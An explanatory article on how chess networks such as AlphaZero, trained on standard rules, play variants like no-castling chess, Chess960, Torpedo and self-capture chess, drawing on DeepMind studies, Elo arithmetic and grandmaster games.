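# How chess networks trained on standard rules play Chess960, no-castling chess and other variants

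## What a chess network learns and what a rule change takes away

A chess network is an artificial neural network that takes a chess position as input and outputs numbers that a program can use to choose a move. The strongest chess programs now rely on these networks, most of which learned from standard chess, with its usual rules and starting position. Chess variants change a rule, the starting position or the condition for winning. They help test what a network has learned, because some preferences make sense only under a particular rule. If the network still acts on such a preference after the rule is removed, it is following a habit carried over from standard chess.

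### Castling

FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, defines castling as a single move of the king and a rook. The king moves two squares along the player's first rank towards the rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. Moving the king ends the player's right to castle, and moving a rook ends the right to castle with that rook. A player who still has the right cannot castle while any piece stands between the king and the rook, or while an enemy piece attacks the square the king stands on, crosses or lands on.

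Castling helps a player win only indirectly. The object of the game is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that leaves the opponent no legal move. Players castle because the king is usually safer near the corner, behind its own pawns, than in the middle of the board, and because the move brings a rook out of the corner towards the centre. A safe king and an active rook are still useful when the rules forbid castling. A player who has only learned to "castle early" can't apply that advice under such rules, but one who knows what castling is for can look for another way to shelter the king.

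### Policy, value and search

Much of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, a system built at DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that computes two outputs from a position s:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The output p is the policy, a probability for each possible move. The AlphaZero papers also call it the prior, because it comes before any looking ahead. The output v is the value, an estimate of the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

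AlphaZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulated line at a time. At each position, the search favours moves that have a high probability under the network's policy, a high average value and few visits so far. At the end of each line, the network estimates the value of the position reached, and the search averages that value into its estimate for every move in the line. In match play, AlphaZero then makes the move that the search has visited most. Even if the policy is bad, AlphaZero can still find a good move, because enough simulations can shift the visits elsewhere. A player without search can't correct the policy this way, because it takes its move straight from the network's output.

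Besides the location of every piece, AlphaZero's network receives four yes-or-no signals for whether each player may still castle on each side of the board. An operator can switch these off to rule out castling, but the input has no comparable signal for a rule that lets pawns move sideways.

### Two ways of training

In self-play, the network starts from random weights and plays against itself, with search choosing the moves for both sides. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules and no other chess knowledge beyond such details as a typical game length. When a game ends, the program scores it as z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

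l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² pulls the value v towards the actual result z. The term −πᵀ log p pulls the policy p towards π, the search's move probabilities, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights θ from growing large.

Training rewards only the result of the game, not castling itself. But if the search keeps finding that lines with castling score well, it visits castling more often, π puts more weight there, and the next update raises castling's probability in the policy. After enough games, the weights hold a direct preference for castling, and the network proposes it without any search having to rediscover why it helps. For example, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on standard chess strongly prefers to answer 1. e4 with the Berlin Defence (1... e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 Nf6). White's main reply there is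 to castle on move four.

The network may also learn something about why castling is useful. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from a few familiar concepts at different stages of training. Material, the count of pieces weighted by worth, began to matter at around 16,000 training steps, and king safety and mobility from about 32,000. They note that their methods find correlations and cannot establish causes, so the result does not prove that the network computes the value from anything like a concept of king safety. But it is consistent with the value output tracking king safety while the policy output favors castling directly. If so, a ban on castling would leave what the value output learned about king safety largely usable but make the policy's preference for castling useless.

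A network can also learn by imitating a stronger program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches, to evaluate positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict one of three things: Stockfish's estimated winning chance in a position, its estimate for each legal move, or the move it rated best. Stockfish itself uses a small, fast type of network called NNUE, which learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish version.

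When a network is trained to predict Stockfish's best move, an example in which Stockfish castles doesn't include the reason for castling or how much better it was than the alternatives. Such a network might therefore be prone to carrying habits over from standard chess. However, a large network may still learn patterns in when Stockfish castles, and those patterns reflect the factors behind its choices.

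### Three kinds of change

**New starting positions.** Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on the back rank but keeps the ordinary moves and goal. FIDE's *Guidelines II. Chess960 Rules* require the two bishops to stand on opposite colours, the king to stand between the rooks, and Black's arrangement to mirror White's. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the knights. The rooks and king can fill the last three squares in only one order, so there are 960 possible positions, including the standard one.

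In Chess960, the king and rook start on varying squares, but castling puts them on the same squares as in standard chess. Castling towards the g-file puts the king on g1 and the rook on f1, and castling towards the c-file puts them on c1 and d1 (for Black, the same files on the eighth rank). Depending on the starting position, both pieces move, they swap places, or only one of them moves. Every square that either piece crosses or lands on must be empty apart from the two pieces. With the king on f1 and a rook on g1, White can castle on the first move, so the usual routine of moving the kingside bishop and knight out of the way isn't needed to prepare for it.

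Shuffling the starting position can also make the move notation ambiguous. Ruoss and colleagues' networks encode a move as its start and finish squares, such as e2e4 for a pawn advance. If the king starts on f1 and the rook on h1, "f1g1" could mean either castling or an ordinary king move. An error in such a position might come from the notation, so it isn't good evidence of a habit learned from standard chess.

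Tomašev and colleagues studied nine rule changes, eight of which alter how pieces may move. One bans castling entirely, another bans it for the first ten moves, and a third limits pawns to one square at a time. Torpedo chess lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board, while Semi-torpedo allows this only from the second and third ranks (the seventh and sixth for Black). Of the other three, one lets pawns also move backwards, one lets them also move sideways, and one lets players capture their own pieces.

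Taking a move away and adding one have different effects on a network trained without the change. AlphaZero handles illegal moves by setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest. If the policy gives castling 60% and three other moves 20%, 10% and 10%, banning castling raises the others to 50%, 25% and 25%. Their order stays the same, so any carried-over habit would have to show up there, or some moves earlier, in the steps that used to prepare castling. Switching off the castling signals in the input might change the policy by more than this, but the network has had little training on such inputs, because a nearly full back rank with no castling rights hardly ever arises in standard chess. When a variant adds a move, such as a sideways pawn step, the network has never learned when that move is good, so it will probably neglect it.

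Some variants change the winning condition. Under FIDE's laws, the game is a draw by stalemate when the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. In the ninth of Tomašev and colleagues' variants, forcing stalemate wins. The board looks the same and every move remains legal, but some positions with a value close to 0 should now have a value close to +1. In standard chess, a player who is winning avoids stalemating the opponent, but under the new rule there is no reason to. Horde changes the goal much more. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. Since Horde also changes the starting position, a poor result there cannot be attributed to the new goal alone.

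### Transferred and retrained networks

Researchers have studied these rule changes in two ways. The first uses a transferred network, which learned standard chess and plays the variant with its weights unchanged. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of about 270 million parameters on Stockfish's best moves and ran it on Chess960 and Horde. The second uses a retrained network, which learns from scratch under the variant's rules. Tomašev and colleagues did this with AlphaZero for standard chess and each of their nine variants, using the same training settings throughout.

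If a network trained only on the variant learns the same preference as a network trained on standard chess, the preference is probably justified under the new rules. If only the network trained on standard chess shows the preference, it may be a habit carried over from the old rules.

A difference between the standard network and one retrained on a variant is only a candidate effect of the rule change, because each variant has one training run and runs differ even when the rules do not. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on standard chess four times from different random starts and looked at Black's reply to the Ruy Lopez opening (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5). Two of the networks put 89.2% and 85.8% of their policy on 3... a6, while the other two put 92.8% and 88.9% on 3... Nf6. Neither move is much better than the other according to opening theory. If one network from each pair had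 been compared, with one labelled "standard" and the other "variant", a difference of more than 80 percentage points caused by the random start could easily have been attributed to the rule change.

No one knows whether the retrained networks play their variants well in an absolute sense, either. Tomašev and colleagues concede that each model's strength is hard to assess without baselines. They think it reasonable to assume similar strength across variants, since most of the rule changes are minor in practice, and they had the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik examine the games. This is decent evidence that the networks play competently, but it doesn't prove that they play optimally, and a retrained network could miss a good idea or settle on a mediocre one.

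The most awkward further difficulty is that the two designs have mostly been applied to different games. Tomašev and colleagues deliberately left out any rearrangement of the pieces, which excludes Chess960, while Mészáros and colleagues tested Chess960 and Horde but none of the nine rule changes. The training methods also differ, since Tomašev and colleagues used self-play and Mészáros and colleagues used imitation. The ideal comparison would use one variant and one type of network, trained with and without the variant's rules, but it is rarely available. The closest is a comparison by Tomašev and colleagues of standard AlphaZero's opening preferences with those of its retrained counterparts, which concerns the policy before search and does not measure playing strength.

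### What a habit costs

A leftover preference can be harmless. If two moves are equally good, a network that favours one of them for an obsolete reason loses nothing. Measuring the cost usually means measuring playing strength, and the common scale is Elo, on which a difference in rating points predicts the expected score between two players. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula

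P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

as a close approximation to the tables the federation actually uses. D is a player's rating advantage and P is the expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. Solving for D turns a match score into a rating difference:

D = 400 · log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

McGrath and colleagues supply a case to try it on. They matched AlphaZero after 64,000 training steps against its own earlier version at 32,000 steps, in 1,000 games from sharp, tactical openings. The later version won 82.3%, drew 13.6% and lost 4.1%. Its score was 0.823 + 0.136/2 = 0.891, so P / (1 − P) is 0.891 / 0.109, or about 8.17. The base-10 logarithm of 8.17 is about 0.912, and multiplying by 400 gives 365 points, the figure that McGrath and colleagues report. Smaller gaps are less dramatic: an advantage of 100 points predicts a score of 64%. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the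 exponential function in place of the power of ten. Taken literally, that would turn the 91% expected from a 400-point advantage into 73%.)

Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots, with the same weights. That gap of nearly 600 points is larger than many of the effects a study would look for, so the difference between a network's standard and Chess960 ratings is not a reliable measure of the rule change's effect if the network faced different opponents in each.

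## AlphaZero retrained without castling

Both players castle in most standard openings, so a ban on castling removes a move that a standard network has learned to predict in almost every game. Tomašev and colleagues tried this rule change first. Vladimir Kramnik had proposed it to counter the memorised openings that dominate professional chess. In *Kramnik And AlphaZero* (2019), he predicted that players would have to think for themselves from the first moves, and that far more than half the games in a no-castling tournament would have a winner.

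Removing castling might encourage attacks, because kings would be more exposed. It might also discourage them, because players usually castle before attacking, and an attacker whose own king is exposed has more to fear from a counterattack. Before AlphaZero, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the only way to find out was for many people to play the variant for years.

### Training and test games

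The researchers trained ten agents, one per set of rules, starting from random weights. Each agent trained for 1 million steps with 4,096 positions per step, or about 4.1 billion examples. These examples came from self-play games in which the search ran 800 simulations per move. To vary the games, the researchers added a little random noise to the policy before each search and chose the first 30 plies partly at random.

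The no-castling agent never castled and never played an opponent that could. It learned everything it does with its king under the no-castling rule, so it had no habit of castling to unlearn.

After training, each agent played 10,000 games against itself at about 1 second per move and 1,000 at about 1 minute per move. AlphaZero would otherwise play nearly the same game every time, so the researchers again chose the first 20 plies partly at random, favoring moves the search had visited more often. The scores therefore cover a range of reasonable openings. To see what the agents themselves preferred, the researchers fixed White's first move and let the agent choose every later move at about 1 minute per move. They call these continuations main lines and warn that each is only one of several promising ones.

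### Castling by hand

The retrained agent has to shelter its king and bring out its rook separately, and the main line after 1. d4 is a good example. (In chess notation Kf1 means that the king moves to f1, and O-O means castling on the king's side.)

The line begins as a Tarrasch Defence, a standard opening: 1... d5 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 c5. By move seven White has a knight on f3 and a bishop on g2, and in standard chess would now castle. Here White plays 8. Kf1, moving the king to the bishop's original square. This shuts in the rook on h1, and two moves later White advances the pawn in front of it with 10. h4. On move 17 the bishop captures on e4, which frees g2 for the king, and White plays 18. Kg2. The two king moves leave the king one square from where castling would have put it, with the first rank open for the rook.

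Black's king stays on e8 for all twenty moves of the line, so AlphaZero evidently does not always replace early castling with an early king walk. Kramnik, who studied many of its games, considers it an open question whether a player should move the king to safety at once or first develop the pieces and claim space in the centre.

The other two main lines use the same ideas in a different order. After 1. e4, Black plays 14... h5, moves the king to f8 and g7, and then brings the h8 rook to d8. After 1. c4, both sides push their h-pawns on move 13, both later push their a-pawns two squares, and Black's king goes to f8, g8 and then g7.

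Kramnik explains the early rook-pawn moves as a way to develop the rooks up the a-file or h-file. In one of AlphaZero's sample games, for example, White plays h4 on move eight, lifts the rook to h3 on move 17, and three moves later moves it across the board to capture on c3. A rook that can leave by the h-file doesn't need the king to move out of its way. In several of AlphaZero's suggested lines, Black's king goes to f8 and then g8, leaving the rook on h8 with the h-pawn already on h5.

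Kramnik suggests that 1. f4, "not a great idea" in standard chess, might be one of the better first moves without castling. The pawn leaves f2 free for the king, so White can continue Nf3, g3, Bg2, Kf2, Rf1 and Kg1. This puts the king and rook where castling would have put them. The plan takes seven moves, while developing the knight and bishop the same way and castling in standard chess takes four.

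This is a strong player's argument, and AlphaZero's statistics don't test it directly, since the published main lines start only with 1. d4, 1. e4 and 1. c4. Some indirect support comes from the 1,000 fast games that Tomašev and colleagues ran from each of four fixed openings. In the Dutch Defence (1. d4 f5), where Black makes the same pawn move, White did no better without castling than in standard chess, although no-castling games are more often decisive overall. In the Alekhine Defence (1. e4 Nf6), by contrast, Black's position became less sound without castling.

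The King's Gambit (1. e4 e5 2. f4) is another opening in which the f-pawn moves early. It gives Black a substantial advantage under every rule set the researchers tested it with, but White's winning chances were somewhat better without castling. This is counterintuitive. A 2021 chess column in The Spectator judges that a sixteenth-century line of the gambit, in which White castles on move five in the middle of an attack, would lose much of its force if White could not castle. That may well be true of that line but not of the opening as a whole. Still, four openings are a small sample, and a higher share of decisive games would raise White's winning chances in the King's Gambit even if the early f-pawn move had no effect.

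The evidence about the retrained agent's style comes from main lines and selected games, not counts of how often it moves its king or its rook's pawns. This limited evidence fits Kramnik's summary that the main principles of development and king safety still hold, while most concrete opening variations do not. The agent still shelters its king when it has time, though in different ways, and it more readily leaves the king where it is.

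### White's score and the draws

Kramnik expected the ban to favour White, and it did, though not by much. These are White's average scores when each agent played itself:

| Games | Standard chess | No castling | No castling for ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 54.1% | 55.7% | 52.5% |
| 1 second per move | 51.8% | 53.3% | 51.0% |
| 1 minute per move | 50.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% |

By the Elo formula, removing castling raises the advantage of moving first from about 13 points to 23 at 1 second per move, and from about 6 to 9 at 1 minute per move.

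The gap at 1 second is probably real, at least for these two agents. Their scores differ by 1.5 percentage points, and with 10,000 games each, luck would typically shift that difference by at most 0.7 points. The gap at 1 minute is much less certain. It is only 0.5 points, on 1,000 games each, and luck would typically shift it by about 0.3 points if Black never won a game, and by more if Black sometimes did.

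*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the 2022 journal version of the study, reports at least a 99.9% probability that no-castling chess has a lower draw rate than standard chess at 1 second per move, and at least an 87% probability at 1 minute. The same bounds hold for three other variants. To calculate these probabilities, Tomašev and colleagues first treated every combination of win, draw and loss rates as equally likely, then updated on the games each agent had played. This gave a range of plausible draw rates for each variant. They then repeatedly drew one rate at random from each of two variants' ranges and counted how often the first was lower.

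Banning castling almost certainly leads to fewer draws in AlphaZero's fast games and probably does the same in its slower ones. These probabilities measure confidence that there is a difference, not its size. Like the calculation for White's score, they leave out variation between training runs.

Every variant produced more draws when the agents had more time per move. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a sign that no-castling chess, like standard chess, may be a draw with perfect play. If so, the ban makes the game harder to play correctly without giving either side a forced win, and the agent makes more losing mistakes at one second per move.

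### The Berlin Defence and the opening tree

The ban most clearly affects the Berlin Defence, which the standard agent strongly prefers as Black after 1. e4. In its preferred line, White castles on move four and Black's knight takes the pawn on e4. White's castled rook then moves from f1 to e1, where it attacks the knight, and White soon wins the pawn back. Black castles on move eight, and the position is about equal. Without castling, White's king is on e1 and the rook is stuck on h1, so this line is impossible. The retrained agent's main line after 1. e4 is instead the Sicilian Defence, 1... c5.

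Tomašev and colleagues measured how much this loosens the opening by using entropy, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. For a single position with move probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Four equally likely moves have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39 nats. If one move has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.17 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

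The same formula works for whole sequences of moves. The researchers drew 10,000 sequences from each agent's policy, without search, and averaged −log p over them. These are the results for the 20 plies after each of two first moves:

| First move | Standard chess | No castling |
|---|---|---|
| 1. e4 | 23.72 nats | 27.42 nats |
| 1. Nf3 | 29.54 nats | 28.40 nats |

After 1. e4, the standard agent's 23.72 nats correspond to about 20 billion equally likely continuations and the no-castling agent's 27.42 nats to about 810 billion, 40 times as many. The gap is this large because a small difference per ply, about 3.3 equally likely options with castling and 3.9 without, compounds over 20 plies.

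Banning castling did not make AlphaZero's opening play more varied in general. Over the first 20 plies, with White's first move left open, the no-castling agent had the lowest entropy of all ten, at 27.65 nats against 28.58 for standard chess. After 1. Nf3, entropy was also lower than in standard chess, leaving about a third as many continuations. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* suggests that without castling both players can expect at least one more plausible move at each of the first 20 plies. That may describe play after 1. e4, but it is hard to reconcile with these figures as a general claim.

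A low entropy may also partly reflect chance in training. Tomašev and colleagues interpret an entropy of zero as a sign that only one line is reasonable and every departure from it leads to a substantially worse position. But McGrath and colleagues' four training runs showed that a network can settle on either the Berlin or 3... a6 because of its random start alone. The standard agent in the castling study settled on the Berlin. If it had settled on 3... a6, its entropy after 1. e4 and the 40-fold gap might have been quite different.

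The Berlin would be lost whatever the random start, because the line requires castling, which the new rules forbid. Most of the other main lines of the Ruy Lopez also include castling, so they couldn't be played unchanged either.

### Castling banned for ten moves

In a milder variant, neither player may castle during the first ten moves, but both may from move 11 onwards. AlphaZero still has a use for castling this late, so it plays differently than it does under the full ban. Kramnik observes that its preferred lines all tend to involve castling eventually, and that it steers towards slow, closed positions until then.

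In the main line after 1. e4, Black castles on move 11, the first on which the rules allow it, and White castles on move 12. After 1. c4, both castle on move 14. After 1. d4, White castles on move 17, and Black has not castled by move 20. In one sample game White plays 4. Qa4, an early queen move that Tomašev and colleagues call slightly unusual. They see it as typical of a style that includes less direct moves, possibly while waiting for the right time to castle. White castles only on move 23, when it makes little difference.

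The agent still prefers to castle because castling shelters the king and frees a rook in one move, which makes it worth waiting for. An open centre is also more dangerous while the king has to stand in it. Since this agent also learned from scratch, it did not inherit the preference from standard chess but learned in its own training that castling late is better than not castling.

Kramnik finds postponing castling less attractive than banning it and suspects that the slower play could produce more draws. When castling is postponed, White's first-move advantage is smaller than in standard chess in all three sets of games, whereas a full ban makes it larger.

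### Human players without castling

Tomašev and colleagues report no games in which their standard agent plays without castling. Lifelong players of standard chess are a rough substitute for that agent, but they know that the rule has changed and can think about the consequences, which a network with unchanged weights cannot do.

Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first no-castling match between grandmasters in London in December 2019. A month later, 13 young Indian players with an average rating of 2457 held a knockout tournament in Chennai. *The first ever no-castling tournament* (Shah, 2020) reports that 24 of the 27 games had a winner. This is weak evidence for Kramnik's forecast, because the players had 5 minutes each plus 3 seconds per move, and tied matches went to a deciding game in which a draw counted as a win for Black. Games at that speed are often decisive with castling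 too, as readers objected in comments on the article. Nobody played a comparable set of standard games.

The individual games are more informative, because Tomašev and colleagues went through two of them with the retrained agent. In the first, Arjun Kalyan had White against D. Gukesh and needed a win to stay in the tournament. Both players made the normal moves of the Meran Variation, a heavily analysed standard line.

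Kalyan first departed from AlphaZero's preferences on move four, with Nf3. This is a very natural move that develops a knight towards the centre and, in standard chess, helps to clear the way for castling. The researchers call it an imprecision in no-castling chess because the knight blocks the f-pawn. AlphaZero's line puts the knight on e2, the pawn on f3 and the king on f2, after which the h1 rook can go straight to d1.

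Kalyan's Nf3 may be a habit carried over from standard chess, but the move is not generally bad in no-castling chess. AlphaZero plays it in its main line after 1. d4, and it is part of Kramnik's plan with 1. f4. In this position, however, Kalyan missed a different arrangement that would have given the king a better place.

The later errors are easier to connect with castling. Gukesh played 7... b6 to develop a bishop, whereas AlphaZero would have started moving the king to g8, beginning with 7... h5. Kalyan then pushed in the centre with 10. e4, when 10. Kf1 would have kept a large advantage. In standard chess either player could put off castling because it takes only one move. Without castling, moving the king to safety takes several moves, so waiting until it is in danger leaves too little time.

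Gukesh seems to have misjudged the whole position in the same way. Shah writes that Gukesh was happy to have achieved his pawn break, apparently 13... c5, and activated his bishop. AlphaZero evaluated the position after that move as winning for White. Kalyan lost the advantage, and a few moves later Black had what Shah describes as a clearly better position by standard criteria, with White's f-pawns doubled and king on f1. Kalyan then sacrificed a bishop with 18. Bxf5, opening lines to the black king, which was still on e8. Shah explains that in standard chess Black would have castled and stood well. Gukesh soon resigned.

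The other game was an exhibition between Boris Gelfand and Kramnik, who by then had studied hundreds of AlphaZero's no-castling games. Gelfand opened with Kramnik's own recommendation, 1. f4, and Kramnik replied 1... h5, which would look like a beginner's move in standard chess but fits AlphaZero's pattern of early rook-pawn advances. The researchers describe Gelfand's 4. b3 as very normal-looking, but by AlphaZero's evaluation it already gave Black a slight edge. In AlphaZero's own continuation, both players walk their kings to the g-file by move nine. Kramnik won, although AlphaZero's analysis also showed flaws in several of his moves, including 12... d6, where the right plan was to put the king on e7.

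Both games were blitz, and AlphaZero's evaluations come from a single training run, so the games illustrate how strong players can go wrong out of habit but can't show how often they do. The players know they can't castle. Their mistake comes several moves earlier, when they develop pieces in the usual order and judge the position as if the king could still castle to safety.

Later events gave grandmasters more time to think. In Dortmund in 2021, Viswanathan Anand beat Kramnik 2½ to 1½ in a match supported by DeepMind. Anand won the first game and the other three were drawn, and all four opened with 1. c4, according to *Anand Beats Kramnik In No Castling Match* (Doggers, 2021). Three draws in four games is far from Kramnik's forecast, but the sample is tiny. The chess news site ChessBase reported that Kramnik later reviewed the games on video with DeepMind researchers Ulrich Paquet and Nenad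 Tomašev.

Dortmund then held a No-Castling World Masters. Dmitrij Kollars won it in 2022 with the same score as Anand but one more win, and Fabiano Caruana won it in 2023, half a point ahead of Kramnik (Rodgers, 2023, *Caruana Edges Out Kramnik In No Castling Masters Dortmund*). After two games, Caruana told Zelbel (2023, *Dortmund*) that "you get a fight immediately" and described one of Kramnik's games as so chaotic that he couldn't tell what was going on. Zelbel was the festival's press officer, so his report isn't neutral, but Caruana's reaction is what one would expect from a player who can no longer rely on his opening knowledge.

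The 2023 tournament appears to have been the last elite no-castling event. Dortmund's main attraction in 2024 was a match between Elisabeth Paehtz and Dinara Wagner. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov chose Chess960 when they arranged to play in Saint Louis in September 2026, according to ChessBase's *Clutch Chess* (2026). Human opening theory for no-castling chess has therefore had little chance to develop, and the AlphaZero study is still the most detailed guide to playing it.

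### Standard engines when only Black may not castle

One informal experiment comes closer than any human game to showing how a network trained on standard chess plays without castling. A contributor to *AlphaZero No Castling Chess*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, matched two such networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Only White could castle, and the networks alternated colours. White won 98 of the 200 games, drew 95 and lost 7.

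That is a score of almost 73%, equivalent to an advantage of about 170 Elo points. The full ban changed White's score in AlphaZero's games by only 1.5 percentage points at 1 second per move. The two results are compatible because a full ban stops both players from castling, so most of the damage cancels out. The small change in White's score therefore doesn't show that castling matters little.

Habit explains at most part of the 170 points. White's first move accounts for some of them, and the one-sided rule would hurt Black even with perfect play because only White has the option to castle. Only the remainder could come from the networks developing Black's pieces as if Black could still castle. Separating the effect of habit from that of the rule would require retraining a network under the one-sided rule and having it play Black against the same opponents. If it scored much better than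 the standard networks did, the difference would show how much their habits lowered their score.

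## AlphaZero retrained with self-capture, faster pawns and winning stalemates

Two of the nine variants ban castling. Of the other seven, five add moves, one slows the pawns down, and one keeps the moves the same but counts stalemate as a win. Tomašev and colleagues trained a separate agent from scratch for each variant, so none had learned standard chess first. The agents' games suggest which standard chess advice still holds under the new rules.

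### Capturing your own pieces

AlphaZero captured at least one of its own pieces in 52.5% of its 10,000 self-capture games at 1 second per move, though such captures made up only 0.7% of all moves. The captured pieces were mostly pawns (86.9%), followed by bishops (5.3%), knights (4.5%), rooks (2.3%) and queens (1%). *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports that self-captures were less common at 1 minute per move, occurring in 42% of games, and that 95% of the pieces captured this way were pawns.

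Giving up a pawn for nothing can sometimes make sense because the pawn is in the way. In one of the published games, White's king stands on g1 behind pawns on f2 and g2, and White has no pawn on the h-file. Black's queen on h4 could give check on h1, but the king would take it because no other black piece protects that square. A rook on h6, behind the queen, would protect h1. Black has a rook on e6 with a clear path along the rank, but Black's own pawn occupies h6.

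Black plays 37... Rxh6, capturing its own pawn. This puts the rook on the open file in one move but leaves Black two pawns down. White answers 38. Qf3, and Black checks with 38... Qh1+. In standard chess this would be checkmate, because the rook protects the queen, the queen covers f1 and h2, and White's own pawns fill f2 and g2. Here White's king escapes by capturing one of those pawns with 39. Kxf2. After another check the king moves to e2, which the white queen had left two moves earlier. Black later gives up the queen for two rooks, White's king captures two more of its own pawns to escape rook checks, and the game ends in a draw.

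Both captures break rules of thumb that work well in standard chess. One is that a player should get something in return for a pawn, and Black gets only an open file. The other is that a protected queen next to a king blocked in by its own pawns is mate, so a player relying on that pattern would think the game was over at move 38. In another published game, Black escapes a mate in one because the king can take its own rook on f8.

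Self-capture also changes endgames. Kramnik gives a position where an enemy piece on b8 blocks White's pawn on b7. White moves a bishop to c8 and then captures it with the pawn, which promotes to a queen. He also shows a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold because the stronger side's king has no way in. With self-capture, White's king gets in by capturing one of its own pawns.

Kramnik thinks the openings hardly change. The agent's main line after 1. e4 is still the Berlin Defence, and White still castles on move four. Sheltering the king is therefore still good general advice, although the king is less likely to be trapped in its shelter than under standard rules.

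A standard network could, in principle, propose a self-capture like 37... Rxh6. McGrath and colleagues describe AlphaZero's policy output as covering every direction and distance from every square, so it already includes moving three squares to the right from e6. But standard rules forbid capturing one's own pawn, so the network would have had no practice at judging when that is worthwhile. Tomašev and colleagues do not report testing a standard network on self-captures.

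### Faster and slower pawns

In Torpedo chess, where pawns can always advance two squares, AlphaZero made at least one of the new moves in 94% of its fast games, and in 28.7% of them a pawn promoted by making such a move. White scored 56.8% at 1 second per move, a first-move advantage of about 48 Elo points, compared with 13 in standard chess. At 1 minute per move, the advantage was about 28 points, compared with 6.

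Passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn ahead of them on their own file or the neighbouring ones, are even more valuable in Torpedo chess than in standard chess. Only pieces can stop them, and in Torpedo chess the pieces have half as long to do it. In one game, White attacks a black knight on b6 while Black has a passed pawn on d4. A knight is usually worth about three pawns, so Black would normally save it. Black instead plays 39... d3 and lets the knight go, relying on the threat to promote. White can't turn the extra piece into a win, and the game comes down to a king and bishop against a lone king, which is a draw.

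Central control also remains important. Kramnik finds that the variant favours the classical approach of occupying the centre with pawns. The Grünfeld and the King's Indian, in which Black lets White build a large centre and attacks it later, seem harder to play. This makes sense if a pawn centre can advance twice as fast, but Kramnik's view is an impression from the games, not a measured result.

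Only 2.4% of moves in Torpedo chess were the new double steps, but their effect on play was larger than that. Kramnik points out that players often arrange their pawns to discourage double steps, either by blocking the path or by putting a pawn where it could capture en passant, the rule that lets a pawn take an enemy pawn that has just passed it with a double step. A standard network might therefore make mistakes well before either side plays a new double step, much as the grandmasters playing without castling made mistakes before the king came under attack.

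The advice to stop a pawn by guarding the square in front of it fails. In another game, a white queen on b3 guards c4, which would normally hold back a black pawn on c5, but the pawn jumps to c3.

Semi-torpedo chess allows the extra double step only from a player's third rank. The new moves appear in 88% of fast games, and they mainly affect small pawn moves that players often treat as slightly passive. A pawn on h3 can go to h5, and one on e3 to e5. Kramnik gives the example of a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence (1. e4 c5) in which Black has pawns on d6 and e5 by move six. The standard reply 7. Bg5 no longer keeps White's advantage, because after 7... a6 8. Na3 Black's pawn can jump from d6 to d4, and AlphaZero evaluates the resulting position as equal.

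Slowing the pawns down has the opposite effect on some judgements. In the Pawn one square variant, AlphaZero's main line after 1. e3 reaches a position where White has pawns on a3 and b2, and Black, with one knight already on c5, plays the other to a5. In standard chess, White would play b4, attacking both knights and winning one. Here the pawn can only reach b3, so Black has time to respond. Keeping pieces away from enemy pawns is still sound, but a player has to recalculate which squares the pawns can reach. The knight returns to c6 on the next move, so the example shows that a5 was safe but not that it was a good long-term square.

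Kramnik thinks the basic principles otherwise stay mostly the same and many games lead to ordinary middlegames. But the openings become much less forcing. The agent's policy has an entropy of 38.95 nats over the first 20 plies, compared with 28.58 for standard chess, a difference equivalent to having about 32,000 times as many equally likely openings. The openings are more varied even though there are fewer legal moves, presumably because slow pawns give the opponent less chance to punish an unusual setup.

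### Pawns that can change their minds

A pawn in standard chess never moves backwards, so every advance permanently gives up control of some squares. This is the reason for a lot of advice, such as not pushing the pawns in front of a castled king. Pawn-back chess removes that reason by letting pawns retreat one square at a time, as far as their starting rank.

AlphaZero moves pawns backward in almost every game (96.3% at 1 second per move). In one example, Black has already castled and plays 19... g5 to drive away a bishop that pins a knight. Three moves later the pawn returns to g6 and the king is safe again, which shows that king safety is still important. In standard chess, the hole in front of the king would have been permanent, so driving the bishop away might not have been worth it.

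AlphaZero also strongly prefers the French Defence (1. e4 e6) in this variant. The French has a reputation for leaving Black with a bad bishop, blocked by Black's pawns on e6 and d5. In a sample game, Black puts this bishop on b7 and later moves the d-pawn back from d5 to d6, which opens the bishop's diagonal and attacks White's pawn on e5.

Pawn-back and Pawn one square are the two most drawish variants. Kramnik sees players pushing their pawns more boldly in Pawn-back, but Tomašev and colleagues suggest that moving pawns back to cover weak squares helps defenders more than attackers, who mostly want to go forward.

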